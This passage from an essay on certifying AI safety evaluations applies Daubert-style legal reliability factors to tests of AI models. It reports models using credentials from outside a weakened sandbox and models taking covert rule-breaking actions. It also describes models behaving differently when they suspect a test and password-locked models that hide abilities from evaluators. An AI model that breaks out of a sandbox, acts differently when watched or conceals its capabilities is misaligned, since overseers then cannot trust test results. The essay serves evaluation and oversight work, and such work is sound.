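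### Surveys of researchers

Surveys show the same pattern on a larger scale. Respondents agree on general principles, but they agree less as the questions get closer to a particular test.

In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about good practice. Fifty-one replied, and 98% of them agreed that the leading developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release and should commission outside audits. The survey didn't cover which tests would be good enough.

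The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers about AI evaluation for a 2025 panel report and received 475 responses, mostly from academics. Three-quarters agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluating AI systems was holding back research, and only 8% disagreed. Respondents were judging AI evaluation in general, and many had probably never run a dangerous-capability test. They also chose to take part, so the true share who agree may be lower, though it would have to be much lower to undermine the finding that this concern is widespread.

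A smaller study is more useful to a certifier because its interviews covered what benchmarks are used for. Amelia Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people who used benchmarks at work or had decided not to. The interviewees generally accepted benchmarks as a sign of how one model compares with another, but those who made product or policy decisions often found them inadequate for deciding anything substantive. Nineteen interviews are too few to give reliable percentages, but they suggest that real practitioners hold views close to those of the imaginary evaluators in an earlier section, who accept the forty-task test for comparing models but not for ruling out attacks.

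Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they invited. The median researcher put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5%. When the question mentioned human inability to control the AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so its probability can't be higher than that of the disaster overall. Different researchers answered the two versions, so the results don't show that any individual was inconsistent, but a median that doubles with a few extra words is a weak basis for deference.

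### Too young to defer to?

One reading of this evidence is that the field hasn't earned deference yet. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. She thinks that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science, and that outside groups should first produce far more evidence.

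Cheng's rule has an awkward result if most evaluators agree with Cotra. A certifier who defers to them then has to accept their view that there is no consensus on the question she most needs to answer.

The other reading is that a generalist needs experts most in a young field. She can learn about an old field from a textbook, but in AI evaluation she would have to judge tests whose faults nobody has catalogued yet. The February survey is a fair test of how she would do. She could have spotted the small sample, and perhaps the miscounted answer if Anthropic had shown her the raw results. She probably would not have known that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, because METR learned that from its own research. In August she would have had no reason to doubt the statement "not yet by a factor of 2".

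Although the second reading is a good reason to consult evaluators, the first counts against clearing a model on their general approval. Since a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, a certifier can defer more readily to evaluators who say a test can't support a claim than to those who say it can.

When evaluators disagree, the non-specialist could issue a narrower certificate instead of approving or refusing the whole claim. It would record what the evaluators agreed the test had shown and which questions they left open.

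Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own view and, just as important, tell a competent evaluator from a friendly one. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face included an appendix on its methods, but METR withheld its prompts and code. The Anthropic assessment shows how easily a developer's commercial interests can get in the way of publishing evidence. A government body could check METR's reasoning by reading the unredacted evidence without publishing it, but this wouldn't help the outside scientists she wants to bring into the argument.

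### Measuring agreement

Agreement among evaluators can be measured, and the usual way to do this in older sciences is to review the literature. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues sorted the abstracts of nearly 12,000 climate papers. About two-thirds took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, and 97% of the rest attributed it to humans. This method would work badly for AI evaluations because much of the best work appears in system cards and blog posts, and hardly any of it states whether a given test is good enough for a given claim.

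Polling suits the question better. The University of Chicago's business school has for years put short statements about economic policy to a fixed panel of prominent economists. Each one agrees, disagrees or says they are uncertain, and rates their own confidence, and the school publishes the answers under their names. A poll of AI evaluators could borrow from this:

1. Decide in advance who is qualified, for example anyone who has designed or run a test of a frontier model in the past two years. For a hacking test, add penetration testers who have never published a paper.
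2. Give everyone the same record of the test, including the prompts, tools and number of attempts.
3. Ask about one claim in fixed words, such as "These results show that the model is no better at hacking than last year's", then ask about a stronger claim separately.
4. Collect the first answers privately. Then circulate the reasons without names and let people revise. Researchers at RAND developed this technique, the Delphi method, in the 1950s to stop senior people from swaying a group.
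5. Publish both rounds, with the number who didn't answer, and split the results by employer.

The last step can change the meaning of a result. If 32 of 40 evaluators accept a claim, agreement is 80%. But if those 32 include all 20 who work for developers, only 12 of the 20 independent evaluators accept it, or 60%, and the certifier should hear the other eight evaluators' reasons before she signs anything.

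She should also be careful with raw agreement. Suppose that two evaluators each read 100 test records and each find 90 of them adequate. They give the same verdict on 84. That sounds impressive, but two people who approved 90% of records at random would agree on 82, because they would both approve 81 and both reject one. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

(observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

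Agreement corrected for chance is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The records that matter to a certifier are the rejected ones, and the evaluators rarely agreed on those. Of the 18 records that at least one evaluator rejected, both rejected only two.

A high kappa would not show that the evaluators were right, since bite-mark examiners could have agreed with one another and been wrong. The organiser could add some records with known flaws, as Kovera and McAuliff did with judges, and count how many respondents catch them. The poll should also ask what inside evidence each respondent has seen. In September 2026, that question might have separated the people who expected a small speed-up from those who already knew about a larger one.

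## Applying the Daubert factors to AI systems and their safety evaluations

A certifier who can't rely on evaluators' agreement has to examine the test herself. American judges have done this with software they lacked the expertise to write, such as STRmix, the DNA-mixture program in United States v. Gissantaner. The trial judge and the appeals court in that case applied the Daubert factors to the same sample and reached opposite conclusions.

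### One DNA program, two rulings

In 2015, after an argument, a neighbour told the police that Daniel Gissantaner had a gun. He was a convicted felon, so he faced at least 15 years in prison if he possessed one. The police found a pistol in his house, but it was in a locked chest that belonged to another resident, who had the only key. The prosecution therefore depended on a few skin cells from the gun. An analyst at the police laboratory concluded that the DNA on it came from three people. STRmix estimated that the smallest contributor, whose profile fitted Gissantaner's, had left 7% of the DNA, equivalent to eight or nine cells.

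In *United States v. Gissantaner*, the trial judge, Neff (2019), excluded the result after hearing three days of testimony spread over more than a year and appointing two experts of her own. The appeals court reversed her in an opinion by Sutton (2021).

| Factor | Trial judge, 2019 | Appeals court, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Nobody had shown adequate testing on samples this small | Scientists can test the program on mixtures from known people, and have |
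| Peer review | Developers co-wrote most of the 50 or so articles | Anonymous reviewers supply the independence |
| Error rate and standards | The experts disagreed, and no controlling standards existed | About 1% false inclusions, and laboratories had guidelines |
| General acceptance | Accepted for simple mixtures, controversial for tiny traces | More than 45 laboratories used it |

Neff and Sutton disagreed mostly about how general the question should be. Neff asked whether anyone had shown that the program works on a three-person mixture in which the suspect left eight or nine cells. Sutton asked whether the program works in general, and left most doubts about this sample to cross-examination.

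Dan Krane, one of Neff's experts, wanted to know at what point analysts should stop trusting STRmix. The police laboratory's summary of its own tests included no such limit. The prosecution then produced further results, including a laboratory mixture in which the smallest contributor had left only 3.2% of the DNA, but without the likelihood ratios or the rate of false positives. Sutton thought this was enough, since the laboratory had tested small samples and Neff had turned down an offer of more data. He also found it puzzling that she relied on STRmix for the 7% figure while doubting its reliability at 7%. There is little contradiction in this, because STRmix could show that a contributor's share was small without being reliable for shares that small.

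Sutton's best point was that Krane, whom Neff had treated as neutral, was president of the firm that employed the defence's expert and had already worked on the case for Gissantaner. A generalist can catch that kind of conflict of interest without knowing any genetics. But the conflict doesn't answer Krane's question about the missing error rates.

Neff worried that the people who developed STRmix had done most of the published research on it. Sutton replied that its main developer was a New Zealand civil servant, and that a profit motive wouldn't have mattered anyway, since private companies developed many Covid vaccines. But government regulators examined the trial data before the companies could sell the vaccines. The example therefore supports having an outside reviewer with access to the records more than it supports trusting developers who publish.

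Sutton's approach is defensible for a trial because Gissantaner's lawyers could still challenge the result before the jury. No one challenges a safety certificate that way, so a certifier should ask Neff's question.

In March 2026 another federal appeals court agreed with nearly all of Sutton's reasoning. In *United States v. Anderson*, Bove (2026) upheld the use of TrueAllele, a program that the private company Cybergenetics sells and runs, and called the program "reliable enough". The program had linked a man to a gun with a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. The company's founder testified for the prosecution and presented 42 validation studies. Eight were peer reviewed, and he had helped to write seven of those eight.

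The defence wanted TrueAllele's source code. One of its experts said that software contains on average six errors per thousand lines, but he couldn't point to an error in this program that mattered, and the judges called his concerns about other errors speculation. They gave weight to what the defence did receive, which was the algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles to try on it and a log of changes to the code. Similar access makes sense for AI evaluation, because an outside team learns more from using a model freely, with a record of how it has changed, than from reading code that doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

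Bove wrote in the opinion that his court focuses on false positives when it considers error rates, which makes sense in a criminal trial because a false positive can convict an innocent person. It would be dangerous for a certifier to copy this focus when judging a safety test, because failing to detect a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm.

### Proposed Rule 707

In both DNA cases an expert presented the program's output, so Rule 702 applied. The law is less clear when no expert presents the output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, who points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

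Federal rule-makers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The first version, reprinted in *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, would require "machine-generated" evidence to meet Rule 702's requirements if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. It exempted simple scientific instruments. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports two hearings and more than 70 written comments.

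The committee then held back its proposed rule. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and that commenters disagreed about whether AI output should ever be admitted without an expert. The redraft covers only artificial intelligence. It normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result, but lets a judge accept other proof "in exceptional circumstances". The committee's note gives the example of convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

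Rule 707 is still a draft and may never take effect. The redraft would need a second round of public comment, and the committee decided in May not to start one. Instead it scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. In May, Bloomberg Law calculated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that no version could take effect for more than three years.

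The draft note is still useful to a certifier because it adapts the old factors to AI. It tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to it. The second is Neff's question. The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, but that validation studies with a low error rate can make up for this. Few AI evaluators could object, since they mostly test systems that nobody can fully explain.

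Safety evaluations raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because testers often collect more transcripts than people can read and have a second AI model grade them. A developer who publishes those grades without measuring the grader's accuracy is offering machine output without an expert.

### A sandbox test, factor by factor

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from it as low. For one of its published tests, Anthropic put models in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, that it had deliberately weakened. It then counted how often each model used passwords or files from outside. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

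| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

To apply testability, a reviewer could ask whether the test can catch a bad model. The 39% result is good evidence that this one can. Mythos 5 served as the known positive, like a known contributor to a laboratory DNA mixture, and the test detected it. Many safety tests have never produced a bad result for any model, so nobody knows whether they could.

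Even though the test could fail, the "low" rating based on it may be untestable. If nobody at Anthropic wrote down beforehand what percentage would have changed the rating, no result could have shown it to be wrong. A reviewer could ask what the threshold was and when Anthropic set it.

She should also ask how often the models completed their assigned tasks. In the 2025 paper *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues found that one popular benchmark counted empty responses as successes. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of its airline customer-service tasks. This flaw can be worse in a safety test, where a model that does nothing gets a perfect score because it never takes a harmful action, such as stealing a password.

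For AI evaluations, the peer review factor concerns who outside the company has examined the test and what they were allowed to see. System cards don't go through anonymous review, and journal review would take so long that the model might be off the market before the article appeared. The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, on questions it chose, which is worth more than an editor's approval of Anthropic's write-up.

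Formal peer review has also missed many problems. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to see whether they measured what they were supposed to. They found weaknesses in how researchers had defined what they were measuring, chosen the tasks and scored the answers. For example, a researcher might measure "harmlessness" by counting refusals, so a model that refuses to discuss household bleach looks harmless. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Sutton thought publication in a peer-reviewed journal would normally satisfy this factor. For AI benchmarks, publication shows that reviewers were interested, but it is little evidence that the benchmark is valid.

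### What 3.1% does and doesn't measure

The error-rate factor is the easiest to get wrong here, because the published figure of 3.1% is how often the model misbehaved, which can be confused with how often the test gave a wrong result.

The test could be mistaken in either direction. It raises a false alarm if it counts a model that had reason to think it was allowed to use a password. It misses if it overlooks a real breach. Suppose that an AI marker read the transcripts, and that someone had compared its marks with those of careful people. If it flagged 2% of innocent runs and missed 20% of breaches, a reported rate of 3.1% would mean a true rate of

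(3.1% − 2%) / (1 − 2% − 20%) = 1.4%

But if the marker never raised a false alarm and missed half the breaches, the true rate would be 6.2%. The reviewer needs both of the marker's error rates to interpret the published figure, and the calculation is simple once she has them.

She also needs the number of scenarios. Three failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%, while 31 in 1,000 narrow the range to about 2.1% to 4.4%. At either sample size, chance could explain the difference between 3.1% and 3.3%, but not the difference between either figure and 39%.

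Developers often report no failures at all, which people tend to read as a rate of zero. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true rate were above this figure, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call it the 95% upper bound.

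| Clean trials | The failure rate could still be up to about | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.5% | 75,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Three hundred clean trials can't rule out a model that misbehaves once in every hundred uses. To rule out one failure in a million uses, a developer would need three million clean trials, and for many dangers nobody could run that many.

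The bound also gets worse when the trials aren't independent. A tester who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 trials, but a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. If the results of any two runs of the same scenario correlate at 0.5, ten runs count as about 1.8 independent ones under the formula for correlated experts. The 300 trials then count as about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%. A reviewer can find the number of different scenarios in the documents, but estimating the correlation requires the raw data and some knowledge of statistics.

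Running more trials cannot close the gap between the test and real use. STRmix's developers could cite a study of 300,000 people who had contributed nothing to a mixture, but Neff still asked about eight or nine cells. The equivalent question for Mythos 5.2 is how it behaves when it has a company's real passwords for three weeks, and only someone who knows how companies use such models can judge whether a sandbox scenario resembles that.

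### Standards and acceptance

Under the controlling standards factor, a reviewer could ask for the written procedure to see how the testers defined "outside the sandbox", whether they fixed the list of scenarios before seeing any results, and what they did with runs that crashed. The handling of crashed runs can change a result considerably, much as the treatment of inconclusive answers moved the firearms examiners' error rate from 1 in 99 to 1 in 66. Testers can do all of this properly and still be following a poor procedure.

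Neff and Sutton both knew about the forensic laboratories' guidelines for such programs, but Neff decided that no controlling standards existed, while Sutton counted the guidelines as standards. In *Anderson*, the defence argued unsuccessfully that the program should also have to meet software engineers' standards. AI evaluation has fewer written standards than forensic DNA had in 2019, so a reviewer will often have to decide whether a developer's own protocol counts as a standard. Such a protocol shows that the testers did what they planned to do, but it doesn't bind the next developer, who may plan an easier evaluation.

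General acceptance depends on whom the reviewer asks. Krane would have included software engineers and computer scientists in the relevant community for a DNA program. Bove kept to the forensic DNA field, partly because so many sciences now use software that he saw no clear limit to the wider definition. His definition leaves out the people most likely to find a fault in the code. For the sandbox test, the equivalent people would be security engineers who have dealt with employees misusing passwords. A reviewer who asked only AI evaluators might hear that such tests are a normal way of comparing models, which is true but doesn't support the word "low".

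### When the model suspects a test

Applying any of the five factors means assuming that the thing under test behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, which is true of DNA software but may not be true of AI models.

In an invented example, testers run a model through 1,000 scenarios and it fails in 30, so they publish a failure rate of 3%. The model suspects a test in 900 of the scenarios, and all 30 failures come from the other 100, so its failure rate when it suspects nothing is 30%. If real users seldom make it suspicious, 30% is the better forecast of how often it will fail for them. If the failures had instead been spread evenly, with 27 in the 900 scenarios and three in the other 100, suspicion would make no difference and 3% would be a fair forecast. The published rate is 3% in both cases, so a reviewer has to ask for the failure rates with and without suspicion.

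The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic had found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and said that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. It would be wrong to combine the institute's 96% with Anthropic's 3.1%, as in the invented example, because they come from different tests and a model can consider that a scenario might be a test without behaving well because of it.

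Researchers have shown that models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, while unawareness increased them. They couldn't rule out that it explained part of the improvement. A reviewer who saw only the fall to 0.4% would have had more confidence in the result than the researchers did.

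Suspicion also reduces the number of usable scenarios. Suppose a test made a model suspicious in 96% of scenarios. Only 40 of 1,000 scenarios would then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and even if all 40 were clean, the 3/*n* bound would be 7.5%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 7,500 scenarios.

More realistic scenarios should help, but a reviewer can't easily tell from a document how realistic they are. She also can't assume that a model doesn't suspect it is being tested just because it doesn't mention it, since it may not write down everything that affects its answer. Some developers instead look for signs of suspicion inside the model, and judging that work takes a specialist.

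### How weak elicitation produces misses

Capability tests have a different weakness from behavioural tests like the sandbox test. A model that can sometimes complete the tasks may still fail all of them by chance. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing each task in the forty-task hacking test on any one attempt. If the developer gives it one attempt per task, the chance that it fails all forty is 0.98^40, or about 45%, and the developer could then truthfully report that it completed none of them.

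An attacker wouldn't stop at one attempt. On any one of those tasks, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^*k*

after *k* independent attempts. That is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. The developer's test would have missed a model that a patient attacker could use to complete most of the tasks.

Better tools and prompts can make a large difference too. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Rustem Turtayev and colleagues reached a 95% success rate on a set of hacking exercises at roughly high-school level, on which earlier teams had published rates of 29% and 72%. They did this by prompting the model better, giving it tools and letting it try several times. They also used newer models, so these methods don't account for the whole rise. Still, the 29% was far from a limit on what AI could do.

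The courts' usual notion of error rate doesn't cover failures to elicit an AI system's abilities. Testers can measure how often STRmix misses a real contributor by making DNA mixtures from known people. To measure how often elicitation misses a real ability, they need a model that they know has the ability but doesn't readily show it. For *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit the hidden ability without the password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough. The methods became less reliable when nobody could supply good demonstrations. Certifiers should worry most about this case, which can arise when a model is better at the task than its testers.

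A reviewer could therefore ask whether the testers had tried their elicitation methods on a locked model, and how much of the hidden ability they recovered. Without such a figure, the error rate of a test that finds no dangerous capability is unknown.

### What the list covers and what it leaves out

Models also change after testing. Anthropic might retrain a model between the institute's test and the release, and a business customer might give it tools that nobody tested. DNA software also changes, but more slowly. By the time Neff ruled in 2019, the version of STRmix that had analysed the gun was out of date. In *Anderson* the defence at least had a log of the changes, and a certifier could ask a developer for a similar log.

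| Question | What a generalist can check from documents | What needs a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Whether any model has failed the test, and who set the pass mark and when | Whether the test measures what its name suggests |
| Peer review | Who outside the company examined it, with what access and what interests | Whether the reviewers were right |
| Error rate | The number of trials and scenarios, the 3/*n* bound and the marker's measured accuracy | Whether the trials are independent and resemble real use |
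| Controlling standards | Whether a written procedure existed first and the testers followed it | Whether the procedure is any good |
| General acceptance | What evaluators from several fields say they accept the test for | Little, if somebody has polled them properly |
| Elicitation effort (not on the list) | Attempts per task, tools, time and results on locked models | Whether a skilled attacker would do better |
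| Evaluation awareness (not on the list) | Separate failure rates for suspicious and unsuspecting runs | Whether the model had suspicions it didn't voice |
| Changes after testing (not on the list) | The version tested and a log of changes since | Whether a change matters |

The generalist can do more of this than Rehnquist feared, as long as the developer has to hand over the documents. Most of her column is counting and comparing dates, and the hardest arithmetic is dividing three by the number of trials. She can reject a test on those grounds alone, for example because nobody recorded how many scenarios there were, but she needs more to approve one safely, because every row except general acceptance leaves a question that she can't answer by reading and that could show the test to be inadequate.

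The last three rows are missing from the list in *Daubert* because the justices were thinking about methods for studying chemicals and birth defects, and a chemical's properties don't depend on the tester's skill or on whether it is in a laboratory. The draft note to Rule 707 deals with AI but doesn't mention elicitation or awareness, probably because the rule-makers had in mind programs that compare faces or paintings. A judge who thought of these issues could stretch the note's question about validation in similar circumstances to cover both. A law on AI safety evaluations should name them, and the simplest way would be to require every developer to publish the number of attempts per task, the failure rate among runs in which the model didn't suspect a test, and the version tested.
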